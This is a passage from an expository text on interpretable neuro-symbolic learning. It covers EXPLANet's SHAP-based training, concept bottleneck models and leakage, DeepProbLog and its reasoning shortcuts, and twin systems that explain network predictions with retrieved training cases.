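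The method penalises the detector for a connection the classifier made because, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues reason, repeated detection errors may be the cause. If the detector keeps wrongly detecting trefoil arches on Renaissance buildings, the classifier will learn, correctly, that these detections are a sign of the Renaissance. Better detection would remove the pattern. However, the weight only increases the penalty for the detector's ordinary errors. It doesn't push the detector to drop the arch, which may be real.

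An element with a SHAP value of zero also incurs no penalty. In the example, the trefoil arch contributed nothing towards Gothic, the one style it should support, but the formula still gives it a conflict of zero.

### Measuring agreement with the experts

A graph edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues drew a graph of the model's behaviour on each test photograph. The graph links an element to a style if the detector found the element and this raised the style's probability, or if the detector didn't find it and its absence lowered the probability. They then measured the edit distance between this graph and the matching part of the expert graph. In effect, the distance is the number of links that the experts would reject. The graph for the example photograph has six links, and only the one between the trefoil arch and the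 Renaissance is wrong, so the distance is 1.

These are the results with Faster R-CNN:

| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Distance from the expert graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without SHAP-Backprop | 86.8 | 0.93 |
| Linear, by box | 86.3 | 0.69 |
| Exponential, by box | 88.6 | 1.16 |
| Linear, by photograph | 87.2 | 0.55 |
| Exponential, by photograph | 88.6 | 1.09 |

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend the per-photograph linear version, which reduced the distance from 0.93 to 0.55. They suggest that the exponential version did worse because it concentrates on extreme errors, but the two formulas give almost identical weights for small conflicts. A conflict of 0.04 gives weights of 1.040 and 1.041, and one of 0.16, the size of the largest SHAP value in the example, gives 1.16 and 1.17. Unless much larger conflicts were common, differences this small can hardly have doubled the distance. Chance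 variation between training runs probably explains much of these results, possibly including the linear version's improvement.

A second dataset, PASCAL-Part, has 20 classes of objects, such as cows and buses, and 44 kinds of parts. On this dataset, the recommended version reduced the distance only from 0.45 to 0.42, and the other three increased it. EXPLANet was also less accurate than ResNet-101, at 82.4 percent compared with 87.2 percent, partly because the list of parts is the same for cars and buses and has one label for the legs of people and sheep.

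### Conformity and faithfulness

Even a reliable fall in this distance wouldn't show that the explanations had become more faithful to the model. A program that ignored the model and always printed the expert graph would match the experts perfectly but explain nothing about the model. And if a classifier really does use trefoil arches as evidence of Renaissance style, a faithful explanation has to show this, which will worsen its score.

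If the SHAP values are accurate, a lower distance means that the classifier now uses the elements more as an art historian would. This conformity helps anyone who has to check its answers, but the explanation that a user sees is still post-hoc, because SHAP plays no part in predicting the style. Using SHAP in training also makes it less useful as a check afterwards, since the training favours models whose SHAP values look right, whether or not the values are accurate.

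A better reason to consider EXPLANet faithful, which doesn't depend on SHAP or the graph, is that its style network receives only 14 named numbers. A reader can therefore see all the information available to it. Anyone can also set the number for the trefoil arch to zero, run the network again and see whether the predicted style changes.

### Concept bottleneck models

Other models use the same two-stage design without an expert graph. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. If $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a label, the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Developers can train $f$ on the true concepts, train it on the scores from an already trained $g$, or train both networks together. EXPLANet's standard training uses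 the second method.

Koh and colleagues predicted the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, from ten concepts such as bone spurs. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. They also classified photographs of 200 bird species using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The jointly trained model was wrong 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

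The main attraction of bottleneck models is that people can correct a concept and see the prediction change. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with a radiologist's values, the typical error fell to about 0.3. They also tried a post-hoc alternative, training a simple linear model to predict the concepts from an ordinary network's internal numbers. It got 9 percent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models.

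### Concept leakage

All this assumes that a score for "bone spur" contains only information about bone spurs. When it contains extra information that helps predict the label, researchers call this concept leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no, and a model using the true answers could only guess. They first trained the concept network without information about odd and even, then trained a second network on its scores. The second network was right 69 percent of the time.

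The model could do this because the scores were probabilities. A probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also contains some information about the shape of digits that aren't 4s. A user who saw that the prediction was based on "is a 4" would not learn the real reason the model called a digit odd.

EXPLANet's element scores can have the same problem. A total of 1.35 for rounded arches could come from one clear arch and one doubtful one, or from several doubtful ones, and the style network could use such differences. The RetinaNet version adds up even the low probabilities, which makes more leakage possible. This may have contributed to its higher accuracy, although RetinaNet was also better at detecting the elements.

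### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews. Rounding would have made the digit model fail, since every score would have become a no. But it is not guaranteed to work in general. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

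Another approach adds a penalty for leakage to the training loss. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this reduced a measure of leaked label information from 0.208 to 0.145, leaving most of the leakage in place.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead restricts which concepts can influence which labels. If EXPLANet's second network had the art historians' graph built in this way, a trefoil arch could not count towards the Renaissance label, and nobody would need SHAP to discourage it. But the score for a permitted link could still carry extra information.

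A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one, ECBM, scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image and bypassed its concepts. The concepts therefore did not explain its predictions.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In one experiment, a bird classifier restricted to only 22 labelled concepts identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3 percent, predicted the concepts about as well, and gave its largest weights to almost the same concepts. Its training added a loss that rewards correct answers when all the concepts have their true values, which kept the model responsive to corrections.

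This is strong evidence that the leaky model is useful, but weaker evidence for its explanations. The unlabelled units must account for most of the gain of 26 percentage points, and a list of 22 concepts can't show what they contributed. The restricted model is often wrong, but its final stage used only the 22 concept scores.

Corrections can also make a prediction worse when a user makes only some of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss and corrected 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2 percent of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any correction that makes the prediction worse reduced this share to 51.4 percent and hardly changed accuracy. The remaining harm was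 very small on average, but a person who corrects only one concept still can't be sure that the answer has improved.

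## A logic program that reasons over neural predictions

A concept bottleneck model uses a second trained network to turn its concepts into an answer. When people already know how the answer follows from the concepts, they can write that step down instead. For example, when adding two handwritten digits, rules for recognising a 3 are hard to write, but the rule for addition is short and exact. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for such problems. A neural network classifies the images, and a logic program computes the answer from its predictions. The rules run every time the system makes a prediction, whereas in the image labeller that Donadello and colleagues trained with fuzzy logic, the rules only shaped the weights.

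### From images to a sum

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In a standard ProbLog example, a person enters the starting probabilities, which are 0.1 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake, and 0.5 for Mary hearing the alarm when it goes off. Either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, so it goes off with probability $1-0.9\times0.8$, or 0.28. Mary phones if she hears it, so she phones with probability 0.14.

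A neural predicate is a statement whose probability comes from a neural network instead. Here `digit(Image, N)` means that an image shows the digit N. For each image, the network supplies ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which add up to 1. The rule for addition needs only one statement:

```
addition(ImageA, ImageB, Sum) :-
    digit(ImageA, A), digit(ImageB, B), Sum is A + B.
```

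The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas between the conditions mean "and".

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5. It gives the second image 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 3. DeepProbLog treats the two readings as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities within each pair of digits and adds up the pairs that have the right total. For a sum of 8, this gives

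$$P(8)=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.72+0.02=0.74$$

The rest of the probability goes to 10 (0.18, from 5 + 5) and 6 (0.08, from 3 + 3). The answer is therefore 8, and the explanation is its most probable derivation, "3 + 5". In general, with $c=(c_1,c_2)$ for a possible reading of images $x_1$ and $x_2$, the probability of a sum $y$ is

$$P(y)=\sum_{c\,:\,c_1+c_2=y}p(c_1\mid x_1)\,p(c_2\mid x_2)$$

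### Learning digits from sums

The training data contain pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for single digits. Training minimises $-\log P(y)$ for the correct sum $y$, which makes that sum more probable. Since $P$ consists only of additions and multiplications, its derivatives are easy to calculate. In the example, the derivative of $P(8)$ with respect to the probability that the first image is a 3 is 0.9, the probability that the second is a 5. The derivative with respect to the probability that the first image is a 5 is only 0.1.

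DeepProbLog hands these derivatives to the network, and backpropagation does the rest. For a loss $L$, a network weight $\theta$ and the network's output probabilities $p_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\sum_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial\theta}$$

The logic program supplies $\partial P/\partial p_i$ and the network supplies $\partial p_i/\partial\theta$, so neither needs to know how the other works.

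Once the sum is known to be 8, the probability that the first image is a 3 rises from 0.8 to 0.72/0.74, or 0.97, and training pushes the network towards that figure. The network's guess about one image serves as evidence about the other, and over thousands of pairs this can teach it all ten digits. But because it learns partly from its own guesses, a consistent set of wrong guesses can also reinforce itself.

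### Accuracy against a plain network

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the system with conventional networks that took all the images at once and chose among the possible sums. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These are the percentages of correct sums on new images:

| Numbers added | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
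|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| One digit each | 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |
| Two digits each | 15,000 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 1.3 | 87.2 |
| Two digits each | 150 | 0.8 | 72.7 |

DeepProbLog's lead is largest when data are scarce, as KBANN's was on promoters, although its result with 300 examples varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 25 points). The comparison is also rather uneven, because the plain network had to learn both to read and to add, while DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition. The table measures the value of having a correct and complete rule, which few real problems have.

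A better sign that the network had learned digits is that it could be reused. Manhaeve and colleagues put the network trained on one-digit sums, without further training, into a program for two-digit numbers, where it got 93.4 percent right. This is close to the roughly 94.5 percent expected for reading four digits correctly, given that the network read two correctly 97.2 percent of the time.

The program can also include assumptions about the data. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the training sums with random numbers and added a rule that each label is random with some unknown probability. With 80 percent of the labels replaced, this version was right 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.4 percent without the extra rule and 8.8 percent for the plain network. It also estimated the share of random labels at 0.803. Anyone can understand what that number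 refers to, unlike the weights in the digit network.

### The cost of exact inference

Two images of digits have 100 possible readings, and two four-digit numbers, which take up eight images, have 100 million. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all. It first drops statements that can't affect the result, such as those involving the digit 9 when the sum is 8. It then turns the remaining rules into a logical formula and compiles that into a circuit of additions and multiplications, in which many readings can share the same intermediate results. It can also reuse circuits, and one-digit addition needs 19 of them, one for each possible sum.

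Preparing a circuit for one-digit addition took about 0.01 seconds, and running it together with the network took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tried, preparation took 1.3 seconds. The underlying counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, and no known method is fast on every program.

In the experiments reported in *DPNL* (2026), DeepProbLog handled two-digit numbers but did not finish with three digits or more. DPNL, a newer algorithm for the same kind of inference, gave exact answers for four-digit numbers, taking 6.1 seconds per example for the logical part. Its mode that stops once the error is small enough took 0.67 seconds, and its mode that can stop at any time with its best estimate so far took 0.27 seconds. Both stayed within about one percentage point of the exact version's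 accuracy. *DeepProofLog* (2025) treats a proof as a series of choices and uses dynamic programming, which solves each repeated subproblem only once. On digit addition it was about as accurate as other exact systems and much faster to train.

Approximation makes explanations slightly less reliable. An approximate method may skip some derivations, so the best one it finds is not necessarily the best that exists.

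### Right sums from wrong digits

Suppose the training data contain only four sums. A network could read them like this:

| Digits in the images | Correct sum | The network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 + 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 + 3 |

This network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, yet it gets every sum in these examples right. The loss is as low as it can go, so further training on the same examples won't correct the misreadings. Its explanation for the last pair would be "3 + 3 = 6", which is valid arithmetic, but the pictures don't contain those digits. If it were shown a 3 and a 4, it would answer 5 instead of 7.

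*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true assignment. A shortcut gives concepts the wrong meaning, unlike concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries extra information on top of its intended meaning.

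They also show how to count the possibilities. Let $\alpha$ be a mapping from the true concepts to the ones the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The number of mappings that fit the training data is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every combination } g \text{ in the data}\bigr\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One of these mappings is correct and all the others are shortcuts. If the network reads each image separately and can report any digit from 0 to 9, six mappings fit the four sums above. It can read a 2 as anything from 0 to 5, and that choice then fixes its readings of 3 and 4. Adding a single example, two 2s with the sum 4, would leave only the correct mapping.

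A shortcut is therefore possible when the rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong concepts, the training examples don't rule those concepts out, and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping. The training objective also matters because it can penalise some wrong mappings even when they give the right answers.

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that swaps the two concepts will still stop the car whenever it should, even if the training set contains every possible combination of pedestrians and lights. But if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

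Manhaeve and colleagues, who developed DeepProbLog, had already encountered milder versions of this. When they replaced the written sum with a third image, the network soon learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In another test, two networks had to learn to tell heads from tails on a pair of coins from only the labels "same" and "different". Of 100 runs, 11 ended with the intended reading, 33 with another reading that fitted the labels equally well, and 56 with no solution.

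### How common shortcuts are

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on digit addition with every pair of digits in the data, but let one network read both images together. They repeated the training until they had 30 models with nearly perfect likelihood, and 96.7 percent of these had learned a shortcut. With Logic Tensor Networks, 100 percent had, so the problem isn't limited to probabilistic logic.

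Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a set of tests called rsbench, which scores a model's answers and its concepts separately. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's detections are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepProbLog scored as follows:

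| Task | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, with only some even and some odd pairs in training | 94 | 6 |
| Recognising patterns of coloured shapes | 87 | 25 |
| Choosing driving actions in computer-generated traffic scenes | 80 | 49 |

Guessing digits at random would score about 10 for concepts, so the 6 in the first row means the network is consistently wrong. The table shows that the system often learns a shortcut when one is available, but not how common shortcuts are in ordinary use, because Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks to allow them.

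They also tried the ambulance rule on the traffic scenes. DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 80 to 62, while an ordinary network's fell from 93 to 47, so poor concepts with correct rules were still better than no rules. But the score of a model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, fell only from 90 to 81. Good general-purpose vision apparently helped more here than the traffic rules did.

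Marconato and colleagues found a similar result on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images with 21 concepts such as "red light" and "obstacle". DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts.

### Checking a task before training

Because shortcuts depend largely on the rules and the data, developers can look for them before training. The rsbench suite includes a program, countrss, that counts the mappings in the formula above. For three bits and the rule "an odd number of them are 1", it finds 24 mappings that fit a complete training set, including the correct one. With a single training example, it finds 192. The program must be given the combinations of concepts that occur in the data, and for large tasks it can only estimate the count.

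*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the rules allow any shortcut at all. Checking that no two concepts can trade places is not enough to rule shortcuts out. The paper constructs a counterexample in which no such swap produces a shortcut but a longer cycle does, with one concept taking the place of a second, the second that of a third, and so on.

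Some shortcuts are symmetries of the rules, meaning relabellings that turn every valid solution into another valid one. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) investigates when symmetries account for all the alternative solutions. Swapping pedestrians and red lights is a symmetry. The faulty digit reader above isn't one, because it reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and no relabelling could separate them again. People sometimes let a system learn its concepts freely and plan to match them with the right names later, which works for swapped concepts but not for merged ones.

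### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to restrict the network. When Marconato and colleagues made DeepProbLog read each digit separately, the share of models with shortcuts fell from 96.7 percent to zero. This also explains why the original addition experiments went well, since they used a single digit reader for both images and had many varied pairs. But separate reading is not enough when many pairs are missing from the data. It is also harder to do for a street scene, where the system first has to find the objects and may miss some.

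A second task that uses the same concepts can remove the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of digits with their sums, their products or both. The concept score was 0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both. The faulty reader above would get the products wrong, because 2 × 4 is 8 and 3 × 3 is 9. However, somebody has to find a second task that helps and label it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that asking for both the sum of two digits and which is larger can still leave a shortcut.

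The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, but the results are uneven. On the task with even and odd pairs, adding some digit labels left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 when training also included an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often. Adding a term that required the network to keep enough information to reconstruct the images raised it to 96.2. On the dashcam images, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2, so a developer who looked only at the action score would have chosen the model with worse concepts.

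In principle, ruling out every shortcut this way can require labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) greatly improves concept predictions with very few labels. Its system represents each concept by the average of the network's internal vectors for that concept's labelled examples, and classifies a new input by its distance from these averages. Each training step therefore takes account of what the input resembles as well as what would satisfy the rules. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on the even-and-odd task and from 25 to 94 on the coloured shapes.

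These are the best results for the effort required, and this method is probably the remedy to try first when a task's concepts are clearly distinct. It relies on examples of the same concept being close together in the network's latent space, which is more likely for handwritten 3s than for "obstacle". According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, neither concept labels nor this method has removed all shortcuts on the dashcam images.

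In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tied each network output to exactly one logical statement. On variants of the digit tasks, this significantly reduced shortcuts compared with methods that pass soft probabilities to the logic.

### Showing doubt about the concepts

DeepProbLog can't easily report uncertainty about what a concept means when the labels leave it open, because it treats the readings of different images as independent. Suppose two images show a 2 and a 3, and the labels fit "2 + 3" and "3 + 2" equally well. To represent both readings equally, the network would have to give each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 2 and 0.5 of being a 3. The program would then also give 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 a probability of 0.25 each, which leaves only 0.5 for the correct sum. Training penalises this, which pushes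 the network towards a confident reading even when the data don't favour one.

The overview describes a method called bears, which trains several networks and rewards them for finding different readings that all give the right answers. It averages whole readings instead of single digits, which lowers confidence in the digits without lowering confidence in their sum. For the car, the networks would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough, but each one still has to be trained and run. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on bears in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and in how accurately it identified concepts under changed conditions.

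Both methods show which concepts to distrust, but neither removes a shortcut. Developers can label those concepts first, which takes fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary DeepProbLog model's confidence.

### What the derivation explains

DeepProbLog's derivations are built-in explanations. The system multiplied 0.8 by 0.9 to get 0.72, and "3 + 5" contributed 97 percent of the probability of the answer 8. With exact inference, nobody has to estimate how faithfully the derivations describe the logical part of the computation. When a network's predictions are very uncertain, the best derivation may contribute only a small share of the total probability, so an interface should show that share next to the derivation.

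The derivation starts from the network's outputs, so it does not explain the 0.8. That number comes from about 44,000 weights in the original digit network, which is small by current standards but no easier to interpret than a larger one. A user who wants to know why the first image counts as a 3 would need a post-hoc method such as a heatmap, which may not faithfully show how the network reached its output.

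Shortcuts make this gap more serious because the derivation is still faithful but becomes misleading. The network that explains 2 and 4 as "3 + 3" did use the symbol 3 twice. Readers go wrong when they assume the symbol means what its name suggests, which is especially likely in a logic program because a programmer chose the names. Similarly, DeepProbLog can guarantee that the car stops for "pedestrian", but this doesn't protect people in the road if that symbol responds to red lights.

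Digit readings are easy to check if each image is shown next to the network's reading. A person can see that a 2 has been labelled "3" without knowing any logic. The same display would expose a car that reports a red light in a picture of a pedestrian, but a written log of the car's derivations would look sensible despite the error.

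## Explaining a network by retrieving training cases

A system can give a user some evidence for a network's output by finding training images that the network processes in a similar way and showing them with their labels. In the DeepProbLog example, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to an image showing a 3. If the retrieved images are clear 3s, the user has a reason to accept that reading, and if they are badly written 5s, the user has a reason to doubt it. Nobody has to write rules or name concepts in advance, because the explanation consists of training examples.

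Systems differ in whether the retrieved cases affect the prediction. In a twin system, the network makes the prediction on its own and a separate program finds cases to explain it. In Deep k-nearest neighbours, the labels of the retrieved cases decide the prediction. A user might see the same display in both, but deleting half the stored cases could change the predictions of Deep k-nearest neighbours and would not change those of the twin system.

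### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, gave the name "twin systems" to a design that several groups had already built. Their definition has five parts:

1. The system combines a neural network with case-based reasoning, usually k-NN, because it has to be both accurate and interpretable.
2. The network and the case-based module run separately, side by side.
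3. Both use the same dataset, so the network's training examples are also the stored cases.
4. The retrieval step uses some description of what the network has learned, typically a weight for each feature.
5. The network makes the predictions and the case-based module explains them.

Using the network's weights in the search matters because two cases can be similar in features that had little effect on the prediction. Suppose a network prices houses mainly by location. A plain k-NN search counts every feature equally, so it might return houses with the same number of bathrooms in a different part of town. A search that uses the network's weights returns houses that are similar in the features that affected the network's price.

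The definition excludes many systems that combine the same two techniques. In some, a network only extracts features and k-NN makes the prediction. In others, both modules predict, as in several programs for forecasting sea temperatures and oil spills. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found 34 papers on true twins, describing 21 different systems.

The earliest work dates from 1999, when a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology paired small networks with k-NN and compared four ways of extracting feature weights. One of the better ones, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero, measures how much the network's prediction changes, and averages the change over the training set. This gives the same weights for every input, although a garage might matter a lot for a suburban house and not at all for a flat in the centre. The group later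 found that weights calculated separately for each input worked markedly better. However, these weights came from a network trained to produce weights instead of predictions, so the method couldn't explain an existing network.

In the same year, Rich Caruana and colleagues in the United States described a system that explained a neural network's predictions of deaths from pneumonia by finding earlier patients whose data produced similar values in the network's hidden layer. The system therefore compared patients in the network's latent space, the space of its internal number vectors.

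In the mid-2000s, Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham in Ireland got separate weights for each input to an ordinary network by fitting a linear model around that input, much as LIME did a decade later. They used the model's coefficients as weights for retrieving cases. Their group also pointed out that the nearest case isn't always the most convincing one. If the system predicts that someone who has had six drinks is over the legal alcohol limit, a similar person who was over it after four is better evidence than one who was over it after six.

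### Matching cases by their contributions

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) introduced Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE). COLE compares cases by how much each feature contributed to the network's answer, instead of by the features themselves.

The simplest version applies to a network's last layer. Each unit before that layer has an activation $x_i$, which is the number it outputs. The network multiplies every activation by a weight $w_i$ for the predicted class and adds up the results, along with a constant $b$:

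$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i x_i+b,\qquad c_i=w_i x_i$$

COLE calculates the contribution $c_i$ of each unit $i$ for the new input and for every training case, then runs an ordinary k-NN search on these contributions.

Suppose there are two units, with weights 0.1 and 2, and no constant:

| | Activations | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | (1, 1) | (0.1, 2) | 2.1 |
| Case A | (3, 1) | (0.3, 2) | 2.3 |
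| Case B | (1, 1.6) | (0.1, 3.2) | 3.3 |

Case B is closer to the new input in activations, at a distance of 0.6 compared with 2 for case A, but case A is closer in contributions, at 0.2 compared with 1.2. This is because case A differs a lot in a unit that barely affects the network's score, while case B differs in the unit that largely determines it. Case A is therefore the better match for explaining this network's answer.

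When several layers follow the chosen one, no single weight connects a unit to the answer, so COLE has to estimate each unit's contribution with a feature-attribution method. DeepLIFT, which worked best, passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units according to how far their activations differ from a reference value, here zero. The accuracy of this estimate limits how faithfully the retrieved cases explain the network's answer.

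The units also have no names, so a user sees which images match but not what they have in common. Kenny and Keane therefore added a heatmap for the unit that contributed most. For a correctly identified 4, the heatmap marked the gap at the top of the digit. The nearest training image with a different label was a 9, in which a stroke closes that gap.

### Testing the match between network and twin

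Kenny and Keane compared seven ways of weighting the k-NN search on seven tabular datasets, such as census records and credit data. They measured agreement, the share of test inputs for which k-NN and the network gave the same answer. To make the comparison cleaner, they removed the training cases that the network got wrong. Leaving these in lowered agreement but hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

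| Weighting | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.911 |
| Local linear model, using LIME | 0.933 |
| Sensitivity, from the Korean work | 0.944 |
| Changing each feature by up to 20 percent | 0.949 |
| COLE with layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.979 |
| COLE with integrated gradients | 0.987 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 0.990 |

The remaining method, which multiplies the network's connection weights, worked on only four of the datasets and averaged 0.954 on those. LIME did slightly worse than the methods that use one fixed set of weights, even though it calculates new weights for every input.

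The gap was wider for images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, k-NN on raw activations agreed with the networks 70 to 81 percent of the time, compared with at least 98 percent with COLE. The calculation for all 60,000 photographs took just under two hours on a laptop, and finding the cases for a new image took less than 0.05 seconds.

The method itself probably produces part of this agreement. COLE calculates a training case's contributions for the class the network assigned to it. Cases assigned to different classes therefore get their contributions from different weights, which tends to separate them before the search begins. The results fit this explanation. On the three tables with more than two classes, COLE with DeepLIFT agreed with the network every time. On the four with two classes, where the network had a single output and the same weights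 applied to every case, agreement ranged from 0.967 to 0.991.

Agreement also covers only the answers, not the reasons for them. Kenny and Keane describe twins as much closer to justifying an answer than to making the system transparent.

### What people make of the cases

In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieved three training images that people had labelled 0 but that look rather like 6s. This makes the error understandable and suggests that the odd zeros caused it. A developer could test this by removing those images and retraining the network to see whether it reads the 6 correctly.

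The example also shows how COLE could mislead people. It tends to retrieve cases from the class the network predicted, so a wrong answer comes with supporting cases just as a right one does. Few researchers had tested whether this misleads people in practice. Keane and Kenny's survey found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people recruited online. The participants saw handwritten digits with a network's answers and rated how far they agreed that each answer was correct, from 1 to 5. Some also saw three cases retrieved by a twin system, with their labels. The others saw three unrelated digits with labels, so that the screens looked alike. These are the average ratings:

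| | With retrieved cases | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong answers, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Right answers, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

In both experiments, people who saw retrieved cases rated the wrong answers as more correct, by a small but statistically significant amount. The ratings stayed well below the midpoint of 3, so people still recognised the errors. The cases made no reliable difference to ratings of right answers.

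The cases also had no effect on trust in the system, which depended on how often the network was wrong. In the first experiment, trust fell sharply between error rates of 3 and 30 percent, then stayed about level up to 60 percent. People who saw more errors also judged each one less harshly. Their average rating for wrong answers rose from 1.23 at the lowest error rate to 1.93 at 30 percent, a much larger change than the cases produced.

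Ford and colleagues suggest that the cases changed people's ratings because they showed the network working consistently from misleading examples. If so, people who saw zeros shaped like 6s gained some insight into why the network mistook a 6 for a zero. But the question was whether the network's answer was correct, and understanding the mistake doesn't change that.

If the cases had given people only insight, people should have rated the network's error as more reasonable but not more correct. The experiments measured reasonableness separately, and the cases had no reliable effect on that rating for wrong answers. This suggests that the cases persuaded people, but it isn't conclusive, because Ford and colleagues suspect that people understood "reasonable" in different ways. A better test of insight would be to ask people to predict which new images the network will misread, and check whether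 those who had seen the cases are more accurate.

These participants had been reading digits since childhood, so they could easily overrule a bad explanation. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested 96 native English speakers on the same kind of task, using both ordinary digits and numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. Everyone saw a typical example of each numeral beforehand. People took longer with the Kannada numerals and had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

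Everyone in this study saw retrieved cases, so it can't separate the effect of the cases from the difficulty of the script. It still gives a reason for concern. A person who can't read the numerals can judge the network's label by little except resemblance, and the twin retrieves cases that resemble the new image and usually have that label. A patient looking at a scan would be in a similar position.

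### Counterfactual and semi-factual cases

One way to avoid showing only supporting cases is to show what would have changed the answer. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, widened the definition of twins to include such explanations and illustrated them with a farm. A network predicts that the farm will produce 23 tons of grass next week, and the farmer asks why. There are three kinds of reply:

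- A factual case is a similar week from the past: two years ago, with much the same weather and fertiliser, the farm produced 22.5 tons.
- A counterfactual case has a change that would alter the prediction: with twice the fertiliser, the yield would be 28 tons.
- A semi-factual case has a change that would make no difference: even with twice the fertiliser, the yield would still be 23 tons.

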